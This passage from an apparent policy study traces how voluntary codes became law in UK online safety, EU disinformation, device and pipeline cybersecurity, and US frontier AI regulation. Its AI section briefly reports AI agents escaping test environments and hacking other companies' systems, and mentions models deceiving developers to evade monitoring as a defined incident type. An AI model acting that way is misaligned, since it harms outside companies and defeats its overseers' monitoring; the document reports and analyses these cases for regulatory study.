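| Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data | March 2018 | Before |
| Ten of 14 companies miss the government's talks | By May 2018 | Before |
| *The Daily Telegraph* starts a campaign for a duty of care | June 2018 | After |
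| Molly Russell's father says social media was partly to blame | January 2019 | After |
| Christchurch attacker streams his killings on Facebook | March 2019 | After |

It is also hard to show that the later events sped up the legislation. The government had promised its White Paper by the end of 2018, and the paper was already late when Molly Russell's father spoke out. It was published on 8 April 2019, less than a month after the Christchurch attack, which had probably made further delay embarrassing. But the legislation took another four and a half years to become law.

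The later events may have had more influence on the law's design. In May 2018 ministers were considering putting their code and transparency reports on a statutory footing, which would have been close to codification. Eleven months later they proposed a general duty of care. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, had developed the idea for a charitable foundation in 2018. They modelled it partly on the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which ministers had also used for genetic engineering. The *Telegraph* and the NSPCC campaigned for it, and the publicity in early 2019 made a modest code look inadequate.

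In September 2022, a coroner found that online content had contributed to Molly Russell's death "in a more than minimal way". The government had paused the bill that summer during a change of prime minister. Ministers brought it back in December, having dropped duties protecting adults and strengthened those protecting children.

### From the White Paper to the Act

The UK government's *Online Harms White Paper* said that voluntary efforts had "not gone far or fast enough" and varied too much between companies. It proposed that every company hosting users' content should owe its users a duty of care, and that a regulator should write codes and impose fines. A company could depart from a code if it showed that its own approach worked as well.

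The hardest question was how to handle legal but harmful content, such as encouragement of eating disorders or false claims about vaccines, and the government changed its position several times.

| Stage | Main changes | Legal content harmful to adults |
|---|---|---|
| White Paper, April 2019 | Duty of care, regulator and codes | Covered, for all companies in scope |
| Initial response, February 2020 | Ofcom named as the likely regulator | A lighter duty than for illegal content |
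| Full response, December 2020 | Exemptions leaving fewer than 3% of British businesses in scope | Duties only for a small group of large, high-risk services |
| Draft bill, May 2021 | Protection for journalism and political debate | Largely as in 2020 |
| Bill, March 2022 | Pornography sites and scam advertising added | Ministers to list the content, with Parliament's approval |
| Amendments from November 2022 | Large services to enforce their own terms and give adults filtering tools | Specific duties removed |
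| Act, October 2023 | Duties on illegal content and on content harmful to children | No general duty |

Even the 2020 plan would not have made companies delete legal posts. MediaWrites, a law firm's blog, explained that companies would have had to assess the risks, state in their terms how they treated such material and apply those terms consistently. The Act kept the duty to apply terms consistently for the largest services. But that duty depends on an official register of those services, which Ofcom had not published by the end of 2025.

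The government also used soft law before the Act. In the White Paper, it promised interim codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse during 2019. It published them in December 2020 and described them as voluntary and non-binding. Companies could therefore see roughly what the law would require on these two harms more than four years before any duty applied.

By the test set out earlier, the Act replaced the voluntary schemes. A company that had followed the 2017 proposals would have had a complaints system and clear terms, but would still have needed to carry out formal risk assessments, check users' ages if it carried pornography, and answer to Ofcom.

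Hancock had expected to legislate "in the next couple of years". Royal assent came on 26 October 2023, five years and five months after his promise and under the fourth prime minister to handle the plan. Ofcom then had to write its codes. The duties on illegal content began in March 2025 and those protecting children in July, commencement lags of 17 and 21 months. The first enforceable duties therefore came six years and ten months after the promise.

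### Free expression

Much of that time went on arguments about free speech. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, complained in 2019 that the proposals included no assessment of the risk to free expression (*DCMS publishes White Paper on Internet Safety and Online Harm*). Graham Smith, a lawyer writing on the media law blog Inforrm (2020), argued that although the law appeared to regulate companies, the regulator would indirectly govern what individuals could say, because companies under a legal duty would remove whatever the regulator considered harmful. If the law left "harm" undefined, he argued, the regulator could in effect write its own rules for speech, separate from the ordinary law.

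Woods and Perrin had been more optimistic when the White Paper came out. In Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019), they argued that a duty of care could protect people from foreseeable harm while upholding freedom of speech. Their proposal focused more on companies' systems, such as how a service recommends posts and handles complaints, than on individual posts. Ministers added a definition of harm, exemptions for news publishers and a right for users to complain about wrongful removal. Global Partners Digital's *The UK government’s full response to the Online Harms White Paper* (2020) still warned of serious risks to expression and privacy.

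Smith's objection was strong against the 2019 version, and the government conceded much of it by removing the adult duties in 2022. A company facing a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue will probably remove borderline posts whether the duty concerns its systems or its content, so the argument about systems is weaker than it looks. But the risk of excessive removal now comes mainly from the duties on illegal content, where Parliament has at least defined the offences.

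The remaining dispute is about adults' access to legal material. Services that carry content harmful to children have to keep children away from it, and many do so by asking every visitor to prove their age. After these checks began in July 2025, more than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Act. The government declined and has since extended the law.

### Fines, and new duties in 2026

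By October 2025 Ofcom had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025). A year later it had imposed 31 fines totalling over £7 million on 11 providers. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total.

In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) gave these figures and attributed them to the kind of company involved. Ofcom began with small, risky services, most of them based abroad with no British assets to seize. It can ask a court to block a site that is still breaking the rules, but not one that has only failed to pay a fine, and it wants to be able to do so in both cases.

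The Act has had more effect than the unpaid fines suggest. Some file-sharing services now scan automatically for child abuse images, and Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) reports that it closed investigations because providers had taken steps to leave the British market. It is less clear whether Ofcom can change the behaviour of a large company that resists. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into the owner of Pornhub over its age checks. In October it was still reporting on its investigation of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

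Parliament amended the regime twice on 29 April 2026. The Crime and Policing Act gave services 48 hours to take down intimate images, with personal criminal liability for failures, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. It also let ministers make regulations about illegal AI-generated content, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act let ministers restrict children's access to online services without another act of Parliament.

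Ministers used the second power quickly. In June, after a three-month consultation, they announced a ban on social media for under-16s. They planned to lay the first regulations by the end of 2026 and start the ban in spring 2027, according to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026). If they keep to that timetable, less than a year will pass between the promise and the duty taking effect, compared with nearly seven years for the original Act. Most of the difference is because a regulator and delegated powers were already in place.

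The government has also become less patient with voluntary action. In June 2026 it gave technology companies three months to show how they would stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets. Apple and Google offered changes that ministers called significant. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records that on 8 September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told MPs that these changes did not match the scale of the problem and promised primary legislation. She added that the government would reconsider if companies solved the problem first, so they still face the threat of legislation. Her promise still needs a bill, and the 2018 promise shows how long that can take.

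### The EU's disinformation code

Like Britain, the EU had difficulty with content that is harmful but legal, which includes most disinformation. In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising bodies signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation, which the European Commission had asked for that spring. They promised to cut advertising revenue for sites that spread falsehoods, label political advertisements, close fake accounts, and help users and researchers. A panel of media organisations, consumer groups and academics that reviewed the code objected that it had no measurable goals or means of enforcement.

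The Commission reached a similar view after a year of monitoring. In its September 2020 assessment, it credited the code with making platforms more open about their policies. But it found that platforms applied the code unevenly across countries, used different definitions and gave researchers too little data. Each platform also reported in its own format, so officials could not tell whether the measures worked.

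A much longer version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Large platforms had to report every six months against common indicators. The new code was much more precise, but signatories could still choose which commitments to accept.

The Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, then supplied the legal backing. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose, including risks to elections and public debate. The Commission can fine platforms that don't comply up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't ban disinformation, but it lets the Commission and a board of national regulators recognise a voluntary code as a suitable way to reduce these risks. They recognised the disinformation code in February 2025, with effect from 1 July.

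Recognition of the code has two main effects on a large platform. The platform's yearly independent audit must check whether it kept the commitments it signed. If the platform refuses to take part without a proper explanation, the Commission can consider that refusal when deciding whether it broke the Act. This second effect comes from the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duty. Following the code does not guarantee compliance with the law, and leaving it is not an offence. The arrangement is a mild form of co-regulation, and the EU later used a similar one for general-purpose AI.

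Companies responded by promising less. Twitter left the code in May 2023, three months before the Act's duties applied to it. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would drop the commitments on fact-checking before the code gained its new status. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin research group, found that the large platforms signed up to about 31% fewer measures in 2025 than in 2022. The prospect of audits gives companies an obvious reason to cut promises they doubt they can keep. But Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States the same month, so politics may explain some of the cuts.

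Twitter, later renamed X, was still subject to the Digital Services Act after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the Act, as Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* notes. The breaches included a poor public record of its advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. The code had asked for voluntary action on both since 2018.

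## Security rules for connected devices and pipelines

British ministers replaced their voluntary schemes for social media with a law of a different design. The same department, Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), wrote a voluntary code for internet-connected devices in 2018 and then turned part of it into law. American regulators had no such plan for the computer systems of oil and gas pipelines, and relied on voluntary guidelines for about ten years before issuing a binding directive within three weeks of an attack in May 2021.

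### The code for connected devices

In October 2016 attackers took over about 100,000 cameras, routers and similar devices and used them to flood Dyn with traffic. Dyn was an American company whose servers helped browsers find websites, and the attack took Twitter, Netflix and PayPal offline. The attackers' software, Mirai, got into devices by trying common factory passwords such as "admin". A hijacked camera often keeps working normally, so its owner has little reason to pay for better security and its manufacturer little reason to provide it.

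The British government began a review that December and published its final Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security on 14 October 2018. (IoT, the "internet of things", means everyday objects with an internet connection.) The code had thirteen guidelines and asked manufacturers to start with three: stop using default passwords, give people a way to report security flaws, and keep software updated. The other ten included storing passwords securely and making it easy for owners to delete their data.

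Few companies signed up. According to DCMS's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), the government's final assessment of the planned law, only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the code. But a company could follow it without pledging, and the other evidence on the three priority guidelines is mixed:

- Passwords: the consumer group Which? examined 253 products between October 2019 and January 2021 and found default passwords in 9.9% of them.
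- Reporting flaws: in surveys of manufacturers worldwide, the share with a policy for receiving reports rose from 10% in 2018 to 19% in 2020.
- Updates: only four of the 253 products came with clear information on how long they would receive security updates.

Most products already met the password guideline, but very few met the one on update periods. Even the password compliance may not be due to the code, because a California law had restricted default passwords since January 2020.

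The government hardly waited to see whether the code would work. DCMS's *Mandating Security Requirements for Consumer 'IoT' Products* (May 2019) set out compulsory rules seven months after the code and before Which? had begun collecting those figures. DCMS said it had always preferred to let the market solve the problem, but in practice the code served mainly as a first draft of the law.

### Three guidelines out of thirteen

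Officials also worked with ETSI, a European standards body, to turn the code into a technical standard. ETSI published a first version in February 2019 and a fuller one, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The fuller version gave testers a better basis for assessing products, and Singapore and Finland based voluntary labelling schemes on it. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the rules gained precision while they were still voluntary, so Parliament could add obligation later.

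DCMS considered making all thirteen guidelines compulsory at once but decided against it. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical adviser, thought the top three would make the most difference. It argued that the other ten would achieve little if researchers could not report flaws and owners could not tell whether their devices still received updates. Some of the ten did not suit every device, and companies would have needed longer to prepare for them. Two of the three were also easy to enforce, since a regulator can check a published contact address or update period without buying the product.

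The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act received royal assent on 6 December 2022, four years and two months after the final code. It lets ministers set the requirements by regulation, so they can add more of the thirteen guidelines without a new act. Ministers issued the first regulations in September 2023, and the duties began on 29 April 2024.

| | What the 2018 code asked for | What the law has required since April 2024 |
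|---|---|---|
| Passwords | A unique password for each device | A unique password that is hard to guess, or one the user sets |
| Reporting flaws | A public contact, and timely action on reports | A public contact, and a statement of when people will get a reply |
| Updates | Timely updates, and a published minimum update period with reasons | A published minimum update period |

This is codification, since the law added little to the code except paperwork. The law is weaker than the code on two of the three points, because it doesn't require manufacturers to fix the flaws people report and sets no minimum for the update period they must publish.

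### Costs and compliance

DCMS estimated that the law would cost about £212 million over ten years and bring benefits of about £7 billion. The cost estimate is more believable because the benefits depend on an assumption that the three requirements would halve the relevant cyber crime. The National Cyber Security Centre told DCMS that there was no quantifiable evidence on crime specific to these products.

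Industry mostly accepted the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *The UK PSTI Act Comes Into Effect* notes that many manufacturers preferred regulation to competing on security. This makes sense if customers can't tell a secure camera from an insecure one, because a manufacturer that spends more on security then earns nothing extra for it.

Many companies were still not ready shortly before the duties began. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study by DSIT, the science department that had taken over the policy, surveyed manufacturers in the preceding months. Of the 33 that took part, 58% had a public contact for all their products, 52% met the password rule and 27% published update periods. The true figures were probably lower, because some of the almost 400 manufacturers approached refused to take part for fear of exposing their failings.

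Manufacturers found the requirements mostly simple, except the one on update periods. They complained most about the timetable. The law covered products already in warehouses and shops, so companies might have to scrap any they could not make compliant. They had known the three guidelines for over five years but got only seven months' notice of the detailed regulations. A voluntary code can give companies early warning of a law's aims, but they still need time to adjust to its exact scope.

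The government can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. So far the regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), has concentrated on advice. Its *Delivery Report 2025/26* records over 100 product assessments and checks on more than 200 manufacturers' policies for reporting flaws, and describes the work partly as "building evidence for future enforcement". In August 2026 officials were collecting companies' views for an interim review of the Act, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

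The government is now repeating the process for connected devices that only businesses use, such as office equipment. techUK's *Government responds to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security* reports that officials will write a voluntary code while assessing possible regulation. The European Union has gone straight to broader binding rules. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain flaws and incidents since 11 September 2026, and its full product requirements apply from December 2027.

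### A decade of voluntary pipeline guidelines

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens airline passengers and also oversees pipeline security. In 2007 Congress told it to issue pipeline security regulations if it judged them appropriate. TSA instead issued voluntary guidelines in 2011 and revised them in 2018. The industry argued that regulations were unnecessary because operators already had effective security programmes.

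GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that TSA had no regular process for updating its pipeline security guidelines, even though the threats kept changing. The guidelines asked operators to take extra care of critical facilities but didn't clearly define the term, and at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems reported having no critical facilities. TSA was supposed to review operators' security, but its pipeline branch had one full-time employee in 2014 and six in 2018, according to E&E News' *TSA's oversight isn't ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*.

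GAO made ten recommendations for improving the voluntary programme rather than replacing it, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, accepted them all. By spring 2019 TSA had reported new procedures for updating its guidelines. But nobody knew how well pipelines were protected, because TSA had too few people to find out.

### From the Colonial attack to a directive in 20 days

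On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline found that criminals had locked some of its computers and were demanding a ransom. It shut down its entire 5,500-mile pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast, and took five days to restart it. Drivers queued for petrol, and some stations ran out. The attackers had got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. Before the attack, Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA review of its cybersecurity.

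TSA issued a binding directive on 27 May. Operators of pipelines TSA had designated as critical had to report cyber incidents to the government within 12 hours and name a coordinator who could be reached at any time. They also had to compare their defences with the cybersecurity section of the 2018 guidelines and report any gaps by late June, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. So TSA, too, drew on its voluntary text when it needed a rule quickly, though it didn't yet require operators to meet the guidelines.

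TSA could act this fast because Congress had given it a special power in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. If the head of TSA decides that transport security requires an immediate rule, the agency can issue one without public notice, consultation or a cost-benefit analysis. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) cites this power as the basis for the May directive. The main check is that a directive lapses unless a board of senior officials ratifies it within 90 days. The board ratified the May directive on 3 July, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

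### The rewrite of 2022

In July 2021 TSA issued a stricter directive that listed specific security measures and deadlines. The agency kept most of the text confidential so that attackers could not use it.

Operators objected that TSA had written rules for office computers and applied them to industrial equipment. An office can install a security update and restart its machines overnight, but a computer that controls pumps and valves may run for months without stopping, and a faulty update could halt the flow of fuel or make it unsafe. Some older equipment could not support the required login checks. Operators could ask TSA to approve alternatives, but approval took time, and they thought proper consultation would have prevented many of the problems.

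TSA largely conceded the point in July 2022, when it replaced most of the specific measures with outcomes that operators had to achieve. For example, a pipeline's control system had to be able to keep running safely if attackers got into the company's office network. Each operator had to write a plan for achieving the outcomes, get TSA to approve it, and then follow it. Operators also had to prepare an incident response plan and test their defences regularly.

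This is close to co-regulation, since each company writes its own rules and TSA makes them binding. The approach suits an industry whose equipment varies widely, but it needs officials who can judge the plans, and GAO had found in 2018 that TSA had too few of them.

The directives were supposed to be temporary. Each lasts about a year, so TSA has to keep renewing them, and the board ratified another pair in the summer of 2024 (DHS 2025). One benefit of the expiry dates is that TSA has had to reconsider its rules every year, which NIH did not have to do with its first guidelines on recombinant DNA. TSA proposed permanent rules for pipelines and railways in November 2024 but had not made them final by the end of 2025, more than four years after the attack.

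### Planned and emergency hardening compared

| | British connected devices | US pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the voluntary phase | October 2018 | 2011 |
| First binding rule | December 2022 | May 2021 |
| Lag | 4 years 2 months | About 10 years |
| From proposal or attack to binding rule | 3 years 7 months after the first proposal | 20 days after the attack |
| Wait until duties applied | Nearly 17 months | Days to weeks |
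| Public consultation | In 2019 and 2020 | None before the directives |
| Published estimate of costs | About £212 million over ten years | None required for an emergency directive |
| Main defect | Modest requirements, with little visible enforcement | Specific measures that did not suit the equipment |

The emergency route was far quicker once it began, but the British route took less than half as long overall. The British rules also needed no major rewrite in their first two years, partly because they demanded so little. TSA's rewritten directive requires much more of a pipeline operator than the British Act requires of a camera manufacturer, so it would be unfair to conclude that planning alone made the British rules better.

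British ministers had no existing power to regulate device security and needed a new act, although in 1978 they had regulated genetic engineering under the workplace safety act. TSA's existing emergency power explains why it could act within 20 days of the attack, but not why it had issued no binding rule in the previous ten years. Congress had also invited it in 2007 to write ordinary regulations, yet it used neither the power nor the invitation for pipeline cybersecurity until fuel ran short. Before the attack, TSA would have found it harder to argue that a rule was needed immediately, but it could have written ordinary regulations without an emergency.

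The Colonial attack also helped persuade Congress to pass a broader law in March 2022. Its slow progress shows how long a new rule can take without an emergency power. The law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once the government's cybersecurity agency has written detailed rules. The agency missed its legal deadline, and in July 2026 it expected to finish by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Companies were still waiting on 28 September, Poireault (2026) reported in *US*. Critical pipelines had been under a reporting duty since May 2021.

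## Frontier AI in the United States

Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump both responded to worries about frontier AI by getting the companies that build it to sign commitments, Biden in July 2023 and Trump in September 2026. By December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier models. The binding rules come from three states and mostly require what the leading companies had already promised or started doing.

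### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders test models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The other commitments covered rewards for reporting flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, public reports on each model, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on major social problems.

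The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's best model.

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* says the companies intended to keep these promises until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The administration also said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. The commitments were therefore openly a stopgap, and some supporters valued them mainly for that reason. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre, the think tank's director of studies, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

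But the clause stated only an intention, set no date, and left unclear whether a state law would count. No federal regulation has followed, so the commitments presumably remain in effect, more than three years later, wherever state law does not cover the same issues.

### Scoring sixteen companies

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold companies accountable.

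*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays people who find flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

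The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages varied widely by subject.

| Subject | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 84% among the eight companies whose models produce either |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
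| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Giving governments non-public information (one indicator) | 13% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 23% for the security of model weights, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

These scores measure disclosure, much like the FTC's early surveys of privacy notices. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to publish details of its defences against theft. A zero for security may therefore mean poor security or just discretion. High scores can also mislead. Companies that make no audio or image models received full scores for marking audio and image content, and all 16 companies described what their models can do, which any company selling a model would do anyway.

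The study also can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because there are no scores from before July 2023. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments partly described what those companies were already doing.

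### A reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that made one voluntary commitment binding. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of its red-teaming. Few if any models had been trained with that much computation at the time.

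At the federal level, sharing information about the biggest models was voluntary for three months before the order required it. It became voluntary again on 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. He didn't need a vote in Congress because the order had been issued without one. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring regular reports but never finished it. The rest of the 2023 commitments have gone at least three years and four months without becoming binding federal law.

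### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down such a model, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and withhold a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. The state's attorney general could have sued for penalties tied to the cost of training.

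Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, he thought the bill was too broad and poorly matched to actual risks. In his veto message, he also warned that a rule based on size could miss small, specialised models that were just as dangerous. Critics also argued, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that as training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold could miss capable models while catching routine ones.

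Companies had lobbied hard against the bill, and this may also have contributed to the veto. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment found that later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability.

### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It addresses extreme risks, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

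Most of its duties correspond to something companies had already promised.

| Earlier promise | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (promised by 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in 2024) | Large developers must publish one, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety tests (White House, 2023) | A public report with each new frontier model |
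| Share information about risks with governments (White House, 2023) | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; large developers must also send summaries of risks from models they use internally |
| Protect model weights (White House, 2023) | Large developers must describe their security in the framework, but the law sets no minimum |
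| Let outsiders test models (White House, 2023) | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but may use none |

SB 53 also prohibits retaliation against employees who report serious dangers. The White House commitments did not mention whistleblowers, although some companies had their own policies.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A developer's duty to follow its own framework matters more than the fine, because it gives legal force to text the company wrote. A developer that had already published a framework and kept to it would have had to change fairly little, so the law is a form of co-regulation that mostly codifies the leading companies' existing practice.

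SB 1047 would have imposed duties that the industry had not accepted, and SB 53 mostly left those out. Under SB 53, a company can still decide how much risk is acceptable, whether to release a model and how well to guard it. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. Brookings describes choosing disclosure over capability restrictions as a way to build up information for later policy.

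Ziosi and colleagues also see the law as a way to gather evidence for future rules, and think California still has to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. One obstacle is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts on that ground only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone might fall under neither provision.

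### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The legislature had passed a tougher version in June that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to California's law.

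| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

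Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law based on the other two (KPMG, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of all three laws, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. AEI is a conservative think tank that is usually wary of regulation, so a transparency mandate it supports probably doesn't require much that companies were unwilling to do.

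These laws could affect developers nationwide. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, since running a separate safety programme for each state would make little sense. California's privacy laws had a similar reach. California passed a frontier AI law two years and two months after the White House commitments. That interval was short partly because the law required little that was new.

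### The dispute over federal preemption

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from making such rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes this opposition to fear that overregulation would discourage AI development, though it also describes signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks.

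Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, so an executive order can't do it alone. California lets developers meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, but KPMG thinks it is unclear how far such options would protect the state laws from challenge.

Supporters of federal preemption reasonably worry about the cost of compliance, since a developer could eventually face fifty reporting systems with different definitions. But the three existing laws are nearly uniform, so that burden is still mostly hypothetical. The bigger danger is overriding state law without replacing it with federal duties, much as Congress did for swaps in 2000.

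### Voluntary access and the Joint Commitment

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for testing for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any power to license models, so officials who found something alarming could warn the company but could not use the order to block the release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already let a federal institute test their models under agreements signed in 2024. Tucker reported in August that many details of a new federal process for advanced AI remained confidential, which makes its effect hard to judge from outside (*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, 2026).

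During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their AI agents had gone beyond their test environments and hacked other companies' systems. This gave the government a much more concrete problem than it had in 2023. Trump invited the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to the White House, and on 29 September they joined him in signing a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but did not sign the new commitment.

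Trump called the document "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December the companies and a government task force agreed on deadlines. The table lists the promises as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and the deadlines given in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

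| Promise, September 2026 | Deadline agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | Form it by 31 December |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December |
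| An independent committee of the board to receive reports | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The Joint Commitment's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments, but as Stan points out, it sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. Auditors also assess only whether the controls operate as the company intended, so weak controls that work as designed could pass. The outside audits of derivatives dealers under the 1995 framework had a similar gap. Because the auditors report to the company's own board, the public may never learn what they find.

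### Why the incidents produced a pledge

The incidents led to a pledge and not a statute even though much of the public was worried about AI. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The companies signed the pledge five weeks before elections.

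The president's position explains more. Duball reports that Trump, who could veto any bill that reached him, opposed federal legislation. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presents working with AI companies as the administration's preferred alternative to regulating them. Congress was also divided. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that consensus was elusive and that technological advances had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

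Political donations may have mattered too. According to The Straits Times, people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. But Trump had favoured light regulation of AI since returning to office, so it is difficult to tell whether the donations changed policy or supported a politician the donors already agreed with.

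No federal agency had authority over AI models like the authority that let TSA issue a pipeline directive 20 days after the Colonial attack, while EU regulators could question the companies under a law already in force. The lack of similar US authority only partly excuses Trump's choice of a pledge with no legal force, because he could at least have tried to revive the 2023 reporting duty, which had not required legislation.

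The incidents probably also created less political pressure than a fuel shortage or a bank failure would. The known victims were mainly other companies, and most voters noticed no disruption. One group has sued OpenAI in a California court, arguing that the hacking broke the state's computer crime law. If such claims succeed, general liability law could put more pressure on developers than the Joint Commitment does.

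It is also too early to rule out a statute in response to the incidents. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents ten months after the Colonial attack, and the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after Lehman's bankruptcy. December 2026 is only about two months after the Joint Commitment.

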